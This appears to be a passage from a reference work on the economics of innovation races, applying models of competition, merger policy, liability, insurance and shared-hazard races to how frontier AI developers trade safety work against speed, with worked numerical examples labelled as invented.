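In Igami and Uetake's 2016 working paper, the chance that a firm innovates rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three. A monopolist has little reason to replace its own product, while two or three rivals each want to innovate first. Beyond three firms, the chance levels off on average. It keeps rising with more rivals among the most productive firms and in the industry's early years, but often falls among the least productive firms and in later years, when the market is shrinking and firms may well exit.

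The fall among weak firms resembles the discouragement effect, since firms that expect little future profit cut back when they face more rivals. But Igami and Uetake varied the number of firms, not the profit of firms that are level. Their weak firms can also leave the market, which laggards in the 2005 model cannot do.

Igami and Uetake also simulated different merger rules. In a version of their study presented in 2019, the industry produces an average of 48.8 innovations over its simulated life if the authorities block mergers once three firms remain, which is close to actual American practice. It produces 45.5 if they allow mergers all the way to monopoly, and 50.5 if they block mergers once six firms remain. The differences are small partly because none of these rules blocks a merger until few firms remain, which happens late in the industry's simulated life.

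The 2016 version recommended stopping mergers at five firms, while the published article concludes that the current limit of three is about right. The plateau appears in both versions, so it is more dependable than any particular merger limit.

### Which effect has firmer support

The escape-competition effect has firmer support. Only the 2018 experiments and Goettler and Gordon's simulations varied the intensity of competition while tracking which firms were tied and which were behind. In both, tied firms did more research when competition became tougher, whether or not the product was durable. But there are few such tests, and the chip result comes from a model, although its parameters come from a real market.

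The evidence on laggards is mixed. They cut research in the 2018 experiments, especially when little time remained. They also cut it in the version of the chip model where buyers purchase again each quarter, but increased it in the version with durable products. The other studies mostly compare how hard laggards and leaders work, and their results also differ. Disk drive makers worked harder when they trailed, Zizzo's followers worked about as hard as leaders unless they were far behind, and Kassab and Xie's followers worked least.

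The results probably disagree partly because some laggards can still gain more than others. A laggard that can learn from the leader and has time to overtake it has good reason to continue, while a weak firm in a shrinking market, or a player in a game that is about to end, has much less reason. Discouragement is therefore a risk for firms that are behind only under particular conditions.

### How far chips and disk drives resemble frontier AI

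Frontier AI broadly resembles these industries. A few companies compete, each spends heavily on research and equipment before it sells anything, and rivals can match many advances fairly quickly. Standard tests give a rough public measure of the gap between products, as they did for processors. But several details differ, and some would change the results.

In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel would innovate faster without AMD, mainly because it competes with its own past sales. This result should not carry over easily to AI. Customers own a processor for years, but most rent access to an AI model by subscription or by use, so an AI company competes less with its own past sales. A market with many new customers weakens the result further. The version of their model in which customers buy a new product each quarter is a closer match for AI, and in that version competition speeds up innovation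 by tied firms and slows it for laggards.

The speed of copying matters as much as the number of companies. Intel and AMD shared technology under formal licences, while AI developers learn from each other through published research, staff who change jobs, and each other's products. If a trailing AI developer gets about as much help this way as Intel and AMD gave each other, the chip simulations suggest that companies would stay close and keep trading the lead. If developers became much more secretive, a company could fall too far behind to keep competing, and the leader might then slow down as well. Nobody has measured this help among AI developers in a way that allows a direct comparison with processors.

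The hard disk results describe a commodity in a mature and later declining market. The industry's early years are a better guide to a growing market. In those years, innovation kept rising as the number of firms grew beyond three, though each additional rival raised it by less. Igami and Uetake also estimated that matching the best technology costs a little over half as much as improving on it, although both cost estimates are imprecise. If the same is roughly true for AI developers, a company only slightly behind has a strong reason to stay in the race.

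The time horizon is the hardest feature to compare. Chip makers expected to compete for decades, but some AI developers may believe that the first company to reach a certain capability level will keep its lead for good, which would make their contest more like a race with a finish line. In the 2018 experiments, a short horizon made competition more discouraging for laggards, so developers' beliefs about how long the race will last could affect their effort as much as the gap between them. Players in those experiments chose only how much to invest, whereas a 2026 experiment let players choose between safe and unsafe development.

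## Adding safety spending to the model

Firms in the step-by-step models cannot cause accidents, so the finding that competition speeds up tied firms implies nothing about safety without an assumption about how safety work affects a firm's pace, costs or sales. Four such assumptions are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Assumption | How tied firms respond to tougher competition |
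|---|---|
| Safety competes with speed for the same staff, time or computing power | They skip more safety work, so safety becomes less adequate |
| Safety has its own budget | They spend the same amount on safety but more on research, so safety's share falls |
| Safety work also improves capability | They spend more on the safety work that improves the product |
| Customers pay for safety | They spend more on safety, because a safer product is a way to get ahead |

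Several of these can be true of the same company. It might shorten the tests on a new system while hiring more people to stop the system giving offensive answers, because customers notice such answers.

### When safety competes with speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Safety work lowers the risk of disaster but delays the firm in reaching AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share of it goes to speed.

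That race has a finish line, unlike the contest in the 2005 model. The extension of the 2005 model below is this reference's own illustration, not a published result, and its figures are invented. A firm's pace is m = n + c, where n comes from research and costs n²/2, as before, and c comes from skipping safety work, such as ending a test early. Skipping costs nothing at the time, but it causes accidents at a rate of c²/2, and each accident costs the firm L. Doubling c quadruples the accident rate because a firm skips its least useful checks first.

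The firm chooses the cheapest way to reach any given pace. A little more research costs n per unit of pace, and a little more skipping costs Lc. The two are equal when c = m/(1 + L). If L is 1, half of the firm's pace comes from skipped safety work, and if L is 3, a quarter does. The total cost of pace m is then:

[L/(1 + L)] × m²/2

This is the old research cost multiplied by L/(1 + L). Dividing the earlier equations by that factor gives the old formulas, with π₁ replaced by π₁(1 + L)/L. Skipping safety work lowers the cost of faster research, so firms act as if a lead were worth more.

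Suppose L is 1, π₁ is 0.25 and h is 0.3. An accident then costs a firm a year of the whole industry's sales, or four years of a leader's profit. The adjusted profit is 0.5, so the paces are the same as in the earlier example, and a firm's accident rate is m²/8.

| Intensity of competition (Δ) | Accidents per year, each tied firm | Accidents per year, laggard | Accidents per year, average industry | Aggregate innovation rate |
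|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (full collusion) | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.804 |
| 1 (price war) | 0.069 | 0.007 | 0.042 | 0.790 |

As competition moves from full collusion to a price war, a tied firm's accident rate rises 2.5 times, from about one accident every 37 years to one every 14. The laggard's rate falls by 60 percent because it has less reason to hurry. The leader, which does not try to advance, has no accidents.

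Total accidents across the industry rise by 26 percent, although innovation barely changes. Average research spending rises by the same proportion in the original model, because accidents and research costs both grow with the square of a firm's pace. Accidents therefore rise from row to row, while innovation follows an inverted U. The mix of research and skipped safety work stays the same throughout, but tied firms do more of both.

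### How copying affects accidents

Faster copying lowers the industry's accident rate in this extension. The next table keeps Δ at 1 and raises the imitation rate.

| Imitation rate (h) | Tied firm's pace | Share of industries tied | Accidents per year, average industry | Aggregate innovation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.744 | 0.27 | 0.042 | 0.790 |
| 0.6 | 0.566 | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.888 |
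| 1.2 | 0.362 | 0.63 | 0.021 | 0.915 |

As in the original model, faster copying slows tied firms and makes ties more common. More ties alone would raise the number of accidents, but the number falls overall because tied firms, moving more slowly, cut fewer corners on safety. The best technology still improves faster than it would with slower copying.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the limiting case of copying, in which every AI lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, and the contest that makes them hurry would disappear. In the extension, too, the pace of tied firms falls towards zero as h grows without limit. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall short of this ideal because they come with a delay, labs keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals.

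An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI knowledge already leaks quickly because developers copy and reverse-engineer each other's systems. If so, AI developers belong in the lower rows of the table.

The benefit of faster copying depends on assuming that copying causes no accidents, although a copied capability can be as dangerous as the original. If firms' choices stayed the same, the gain from raising h from 0.3 to 0.6 would vanish once each copied step caused about 0.064 accidents, compared with an average of 0.074 for steps that firms make by their own effort when h is 0.3. Faster copying therefore reduces accidents here only if copied steps are somewhat safer than original ones.

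### Testing the other assumptions

The extension assumes that skipping safety work always speeds up development. This is plausible when safety work uses a scarce resource. Gan points out that AI labs use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so computing power used for one is unavailable for the others. The assumption is less plausible for checks that can run alongside development without delaying it.

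The accident rate also depends only on how much safety work a firm skips, not on how advanced its technology is. If the same omission does more damage when the system is more capable, faster progress is more dangerous than the table shows.

A third assumption is that an accident costs every firm the same fixed sum. An accident might instead set a firm back a step, because customers leave or a regulator halts its work. A tied firm that falls one step behind loses V₀ − V₋₁, which shrinks by 37 percent in the example as competition moves from collusion to a price war. A leader that drops back to a tie loses V₁ − V₀, which grows by 59 percent. As long as accidents are rare enough not to change these values much, tougher competition gives a tied firm less reason to avoid losing a step and a leader more reason. Tied firms would then skip a larger share of their safety work as competition increased,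 and the table would understate the rise in their accidents.

The most important assumption is that L includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose each accident does ten units of harm and the firm pays for one. The firm then behaves as if the harm were one, as in the tables above. If it had to pay for all the harm, L would be 10, and only an eleventh of its pace would come from skipped safety work. In a price war, the average industry would have 98 percent fewer accidents and 22 percent less innovation. Accidents would be rare at every level of competition, but a tied firm's accident rate would still rise 2.7 times between collusion and a price war.

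### Releasing now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a decision in which safety testing delays release. Two equal firms each have a new AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or spend a period testing it. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws one that turns out to be dangerous. Testing catches some unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one.

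A firm that sells a safe system alone earns a profit of 1 per period, and two sellers share the market. If the system is unsafe, a sole seller pays L. A firm that releases early has a first-mover advantage, keeping a market share of k, which is more than half, when its rival arrives a period later.

An example with invented figures shows how a race starts. Each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, L is 1 and testing is perfect. A firm that releases alone without testing has an expected first-period payoff of 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 1 = −0.10. Each firm earns 0.287 if both wait and 0.237 if both release early, so both would prefer that neither release early.

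Each firm still gains from moving first, because both systems are safe with probability 0.326, and the early firm then keeps a share of k instead of half.

| Early firm's market share (k) | Expected gain from moving first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.131 | Both release early, whatever each expects of the other |
| 0.7 | 0.065 | Each releases early only if it expects the other to |
| 0.6 | 0.033 | Both wait |

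In the top row, the gain is larger than the expected loss of 0.10. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom. In the middle row, the gain is smaller than 0.10 but larger than half of it. Two firms that release together each serve half the market and bear half the expected loss, so releasing is worthwhile for a firm only if its rival also releases. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to fear of missing out.

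Whether AI firms have a large first-mover advantage is therefore a central question. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to think so: data from users improves a system, customers find it costly to switch, and a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. The Lawfare article argues instead that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep an early firm dominant. Similar technology also makes a race more likely. An early lead is valuable only when the rival also has something to sell, and this happens more often when two systems rest on the same foundations, because they are more often both safe.

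In an extension, Choi and colleagues let price competition reduce the profit per customer whenever both firms sell. Both become less eager to release early, because the market they hope to capture is worth less. If k is 0.9 in the example, cutting the profit per customer by a quarter is enough to make both wait. A higher Δ in the 2005 model, by contrast, leaves the leader's profit intact and so makes a lead more attractive. The effect of price competition on haste therefore depends on whether it also reduces the profit of the firm that is ahead.

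Choi and colleagues do find that, in part of their model, lower profits widen the range of conditions that lead to a race to the bottom. They define such a race as early release when both firms would earn more by waiting. Lower profits weaken each firm's private interest in early release, but they weaken the firms' shared interest faster. Firms therefore release early under fewer conditions overall, but more of those conditions count as a race to the bottom.

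Competition can also delay release. If tests reveal little and the two systems probably share the same flaws, each firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from the result. Sometimes neither releases, even though their joint profit would be higher if both did. Choi and colleagues treat this delay as a distortion, but when a possible accident would do enough harm and the model's two periods count about equally, society is better off if both firms wait. In that case, competition makes the firms safer than coordination would.

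The model covers the timing of release but not how much firms spend on safety. Choi and colleagues describe safety spending as the natural next step for research.

### A separate safety budget

Suppose that research and safety do not compete for resources. In the earlier example with γ = 2, a tied firm's research spending rises from 0.110 under collusion to 0.277 in a price war. If its safety budget stays at 0.02, safety's share of the total falls from 15 to 7 percent. The budget itself may also fall, because a tied firm loses money in a price war and would have to cut safety spending if it paid for it out of current profit.

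A constant safety budget can also become less adequate because a firm that advances faster has less time to learn about safety before it reaches a given level of capability. In Gan's model, safety research always gets 5 percent of a lab's computing power, so any increase in capability research reduces the computing power available to customers. Safety knowledge accumulates monthly, and a year's accumulation cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

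At full speed, the lab spends half of its computing power on capability research and needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the lab halves that share, it needs 22.1 months. The extra safety knowledge makes the final stage about 30 percent less dangerous than at full speed, but the lab also spends more months running systems that could cause a catastrophe. Gan presents these figures as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates.

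### Safety work that improves capability

Training an AI model on people's ratings of its answers can make it more helpful as well as less likely to cause harm. Let e be a firm's effort on safety work of this kind, which costs e²/2 and adds e to the firm's pace. Let B be the accident costs that each unit of effort saves the firm. A tied firm's best choice is:

e = (V₁ − V₀) + B

Competition raises the value of moving ahead, V₁ − V₀, so the firm spends more on safety work that also improves its product. Safety work that adds nothing to its pace, such as research on rare disasters, is worth only B. Competition does not change B, so this work would get no more funding than before. The firm's technology also advances faster, so its safety work may become less adequate even as its total safety spending rises.

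### When customers pay for safety

If buyers prefer safer products, a safety improvement can put a firm ahead just as a cost cut does, so the escape-competition effect applies to safety too. If every step in the earlier example were a safety improvement, a tied firm's safety spending would rise 2.5 times between collusion and a price war, while laggards would improve their safety more slowly.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related case in which one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. The provider and the agencies can both pay for more safety training, which makes accidents less frequent.

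Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because some of each firm's gain is sales taken from its rivals. For example, if doubling the safety data halves the risk of an accident, his formulas imply that two agencies whose services have a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 would each aim for 35 percent more safety data than is best for the industry.

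Safety need not keep rising as competition gets tougher, because competition also reduces each firm's sales and margins, which makes a lower accident rate worth less. For the same two agencies, the amount of safety data falls by about 8 percent as similarity rises from near 0 to two-thirds. It then recovers a little but remains about 6 percent below its starting level when the services are almost identical. Adding more rivals lowers it further, unless the provider does enough safety training itself.

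The provider in Tsoy's model most resembles a leading AI developer. It may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of the market.

Customers can reward safety only if they can judge it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point by comparing AI with the drug industry, where companies do not cut corners on safety to beat their rivals. It attributes this to approval rules, the threat of huge damages, and patients and doctors who prefer proven medicines. By contrast, few AI products need approval, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers struggle to assess how safe a system is.

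Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of other people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images made without their consent. The report adds that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first.

### Liability and insurance

Liability can make a firm take account of harm to outsiders even if its customers do not. Choi and colleagues calculate how much a firm with no rival should pay. If an accident does total harm D, and a safe product gives customers a benefit of C for every 1 of profit, the right liability is:

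L = D/(1 + C)

If customers gain as much as the firm does, C is 1 and the firm should pay for half of the harm. It keeps only half of the benefit, so paying for all the harm would make it wait too long. This differs from the extension above, which leaves out customers' benefits.

With two rivals, the same rule aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm may still want to move first. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend reducing the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open-source AI, and regulating directly where that is not enough. High enough liability can end a race by itself. In the example with k = 0.9, raising L from 1 to 1.3 makes both firms wait.

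However, a firm cannot pay more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses firms that lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that their assets would not cover the damage they might cause. If a firm's assets cover only a tenth of the possible harm, it will behave as though L were a tenth of that harm, whatever a court might order.

Insurance could change this, because an insurer that has to pay claims has a reason to check how careful the firm is. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, says insurers can charge riskier firms more, monitor them, refuse cover to firms that ignore safety standards, and pay for safety research. If a safer firm pays a lower premium, its costs fall, and it can undercut its rivals. In the 2005 model, a tied firm gets ahead by lowering its costs, so tougher competition would then increase safety spending.

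The argument has two weak points. Insurance reduces a firm's reason to be careful, because someone else pays for the damage, so it improves safety only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. Insurers also compete, and some have underpriced policies to win customers. A premium that does not reflect a firm's actual safety gives the firm no advantage for being safe.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, since customers put little pressure on developers to prevent them, but he doubts that the right kind of coverage will emerge without government action. He proposes requiring the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialized insurer that they own together. The rules would bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Having one insurer would remove the competitive pressure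 to underprice coverage.

Even under this arrangement, liability and premiums become ineffective if a disaster could ruin the developer, its rivals and the insurer together. Each developer must then also fear its rivals' mistakes, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firms share the risk of disaster.

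## What race models predict for tied developers who share an accident risk

Developers who can be harmed by each other's accidents have a common interest in safety, unlike the firms in the innovation models. Four models of technology races address whether this interest can restrain tied developers. The models' predictions range from no safety work at all to a joint pause.

### How a tie can remove all safety

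*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care which team builds a safe AI when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

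If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on G, its lead in capability over the next team:

s = G/e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose e is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the same advantage a team gets by cutting its safety by 0.2. The formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.25. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets 0.2 with probability 0.25, or 0.05 on average. To match the leader's score, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, so winning would also give it 0.05 on average. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would do better by overtaking it.

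| Leader's lead (G) | Winner's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% |

Two tied teams could each expect a payoff of 0.6 if both chose full safety. But either could cut its safety very slightly, win for certain and get almost 1. Its rival would then cut a little more, and so on until no safety is left. Tied firms in a price war undercut each other in the same way until their profit is gone. In both cases, only a technological lead lets a competitor stop undercutting.

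This result concerns how close the teams are, whereas the escape-competition effect concerns how intensely tied firms compete. The nearest thing to intensity in the model is enmity (e), which sets how much worse it is to lose than to win. Raising e from 0.4 to 0.8 halves the winner's safety when its lead is 0.2. Greater enmity therefore makes close rivals hurry more, which agrees with the escape-competition effect. When the teams are exactly tied, safety is zero at any positive level of enmity.

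Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. Their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 8 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 23 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, any two teams close in capability take risks, however strong they are.

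### When a small lead does not decide the race

The team with the higher score always wins in that model, so even a tiny advantage is worth taking. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They studied two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with the same payoffs as before. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning is:

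1/(1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

The parameter m sets how decisive the race is. If m is near zero, the outcome is almost a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model gives the same result as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The effect on a tie is easy to calculate. A state that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by m/4 times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cut also makes its own technology less safe, which matters half the time, because a tied state wins half the time. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the safety level of two tied states that know each other's capability:

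s = 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1

The next table solves the same equations for different gaps, with e at 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk, tied | Capability gap 0.2 | Gap 0.4 | Gap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% | 53% | 46% | 22% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% | 73% | 61% | 27% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 78% | 56% | 11% |

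A tie is the most dangerous position when small leads matter a great deal, and the safest when luck mostly decides the race. In the second case, the small remaining risk comes from the state that is behind. The formula is also consistent with the escape-competition effect in races where safety is below its maximum, because tied states cut more safety when losing becomes worse. They cut no safety if m × e is 2 or less.

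Emery-Xu and colleagues used the model to study what happens when rival states learn each other's capabilities. States that learn they are close cut safety sharply, while states that learn they are far apart compete less. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, m. In their main example, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below.

In an extension, the loser can also cause the disaster, for instance because both states test the technology before either wins. Each state then bears only part of the consequences of how careful it is, so both are less careful. If the two states matter equally for safety, with e at 0.9 and m at 10, the safety level of tied states falls from 0.22 to 0.12. This version describes AI developers better if an AI system can cause a disaster before any firm has won.

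Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. American spending soared, and the Trinity test went ahead despite the physicist Edward Teller's earlier fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. By then, calculations had shown that this was improbable. The example fits the model, but enmity had also risen because the United States had entered the war, so the example cannot show how much of the change came from greater decisiveness.

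The space race is an example of close rivals speeding up. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. The space race was probably less risky than many other technology races, so it is better evidence that close rivals hurry than that they endanger others.

### When rivals can respond to each other

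The teams and states in these models choose their safety level once and cannot react to a rival's choice. Firms also decide only once in the AGI race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which varies the number of firms but not how close they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait until they know how to reduce a technology's risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, from a September 2026 preprint, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time.

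Each firm's capability, A, grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a constant speed g, slower than racing. Firm 1's profit at any moment is:

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

A firm's profit therefore rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Let D be the distance by which the more capable firm is above the safety threshold. The hazard, or rate at which disasters occur, is:

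0 if D is zero or less, and λ₀ + φ(D) if D is above zero

Here λ₀ is a fixed amount of risk, and φ(D) is an amount that rises or stays the same as D increases. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Suppose α is 0.08 and β is 0.04, the safety threshold moves half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. If two tied firms race, their profits grow by 4 percent a year. If both advance only as fast as the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow by 2 percent a year with no accident risk. The firms therefore prefer pacing if the yearly hazard of racing is above 2 percent.

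When a leader's rival always races, the leader's own progress raises its profit by 8 percent a year if it races and by 4 percent if it paces, and the rival's progress hurts it equally in both cases. So the leader paces only if the hazard is above 4 percent. The general cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The table gives each firm's value in years of its current profit, starting from a tie at the safety threshold.

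| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Possible equilibria | Longest hidden lead time that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing only | None |
| 2.1% | 12.3 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing | 8 months |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing | 8 years |
| 5% | 9.1 | 12.5 | Pacing only | Any |

With a hazard of 3 percent, either pacing or racing can last. If both firms are pacing, neither has a reason to speed up, because its rival would immediately follow at full speed, and the firm would face the hazard without gaining a useful lead. If both are racing, neither can reduce the hazard by slowing down alone, because its rival would keep pushing the frontier forward. Both therefore keep racing, although they would be better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either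 breaks away.

If tied firms are already above the safety threshold, both stop completely and wait for safety to catch up, provided the wait is short enough. With a 3 percent hazard, the formulas give a limit of about 2.6 years, beyond which both firms race. With a 5 percent hazard, the limit is about 5.9 years, because racing is worth less.

Tied firms in the step-by-step models never stop researching, because a lead always adds to a firm's value and very slow research costs almost nothing. Tied firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can stop, because moving ahead raises the accident risk for both firms and the advantage disappears once the rival catches up.

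In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races because it can advance without raising the frontier, and the leader decides when to let it catch up. If the hazard is constant, the leader either slows down immediately or races forever. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the leader may race to a chosen distance and then pause.

A close race can improve safety here. With a constant hazard of 3 percent, a leader at the safety threshold paces until its rival catches up only if its lead is less than about four years of full-speed work. A leader with a larger lead would give up too much profit by pacing, so it keeps racing. With a hazard of 5 percent, a leader at the threshold paces however large its lead is.

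This restraint depends on rivals seeing each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden, and earn nothing, until the firms deploy them after a fixed delay. A firm that races secretly can then build a lead before its rival responds. The last column of the table shows the longest delay at which tied firms can still pace. If the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing attractive, firms can't pace when the delay exceeds eight months. At a hazard of 3 percent, they can still pace with a delay of up to eight years. These limits depend on the invented growth rates, and would be ten times shorter if every yearly rate were ten times higher. When capabilities are hidden, joint racing remains possible at every hazard level.

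Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay before rivals learn of new capabilities. Greater openness makes pacing easier in their model but can increase risk in the one-time races, where a team that learns a rival is close learns only that cutting corners might win. When firms can respond, openness also lets them see that a rival has broken away, which makes breaking away less profitable.

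In the model, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so neither can make its systems safer by spending more. But faster safety progress makes pacing easier. In the example, raising the threshold's speed from one-half to three-quarters of racing speed would halve both cutoffs. A firm might therefore gain from paying for safety research that its rivals can use, but the model does not show whether it would.

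### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Gan modeled three equal labs that cannot respond to each other during the race. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, while its safety share stays at 5 percent. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no disaster occurs, a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A lab that finishes one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three finish together.

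Another month's delay improves the industry's chance of survival, but it postpones a lab's payoff and lowers its chance of winning the prize. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because it owns only a third of what a disaster would destroy. Racing labs accept a delay only if each month of it raises the industry's chance of survival by about 8 percent of its current value. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, a quarter of 1 percent is enough.

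| Case | Computing power for research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest for the prize plays the same role as the value of moving ahead in the 2005 model, so this race is consistent with the escape-competition effect. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first, and Gan's average over both orders is 65 percent. If the chance of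 catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent.

If the labs shared all their findings, there would be no contest and each lab would bear all the hazard its research adds, so they would choose the same speed as under the common rule. Restraint by one lab has much less effect. If a single lab adopts the common rule's research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent.

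In Gan's scenario, the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, that the prize is worth half of the industry's final value, and that the available computing power doubles every six months. Gan set the strength of the contest to the value that makes labs race at the assumed speed, rather than measuring it, so the model is not independent evidence that competition causes that speed. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on all of these inputs. Like Fudenberg and Koh's paper, Gan's is a preprint.

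The model also predicts that labs would offset part of a safety improvement by going faster. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing labs would raise research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to reduce risk without slowing the race.

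The model probably exaggerates the size of this response. A lab that uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety and 75 percent for research has none left for its customers. It accepts this only because customers bring no income in the model. A real lab needs income from customers and would have less room to speed up.

### What makes a tie dangerous

A tie is more dangerous when losing the race is almost as bad for a firm as a shared disaster. In the formula for tied states, if m is 10, full safety requires e to be 0.2 or less, so a disaster must cost a state at least five times as much as losing. If m is 5, two and a half times is enough. A company can lose no more than it has, so if losing the race would bankrupt it just as a disaster would, e is close to 1 however much harm the disaster does to everyone else. Managers and owners who care about that harm, or about their own survival,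 would have a lower e. This would make them act more safely only if they also believed the risk was real, because firms in these models respond to the risk they expect.

The value of a small lead, or the decisiveness of the contest, matters just as much. In Gan's model, halving decisiveness cuts research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power and lengthens the race from 18 to 29 months. Doubling it raises research to the maximum of 95 percent. No one has estimated decisiveness from the behaviour of AI developers. Fast copying and customers who can easily switch would make it lower, while an AI system that speeds up the next round of research would make it higher.

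Whether openness makes a tie safer depends on how much time rivals have to respond. If a firm could gain a lasting advantage before anyone noticed, the one-time race model fits better, and knowing that a rival is close could make both firms cut safety. If firms release new systems every few months and rivals soon match them, Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better. Tied firms could then both hold back, provided that each expects the other to do so and neither can hide much progress.

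## Whether developers that fall behind give up or take more risk

The discouragement effect suggests that a developer far behind its rivals will slow down and so have less reason to skip safety work. In the earlier extension of the 2005 model, tougher competition lowers the laggard's accident rate for this reason. The opposite prediction is that a developer with little left to lose will take more safety risks to catch up.

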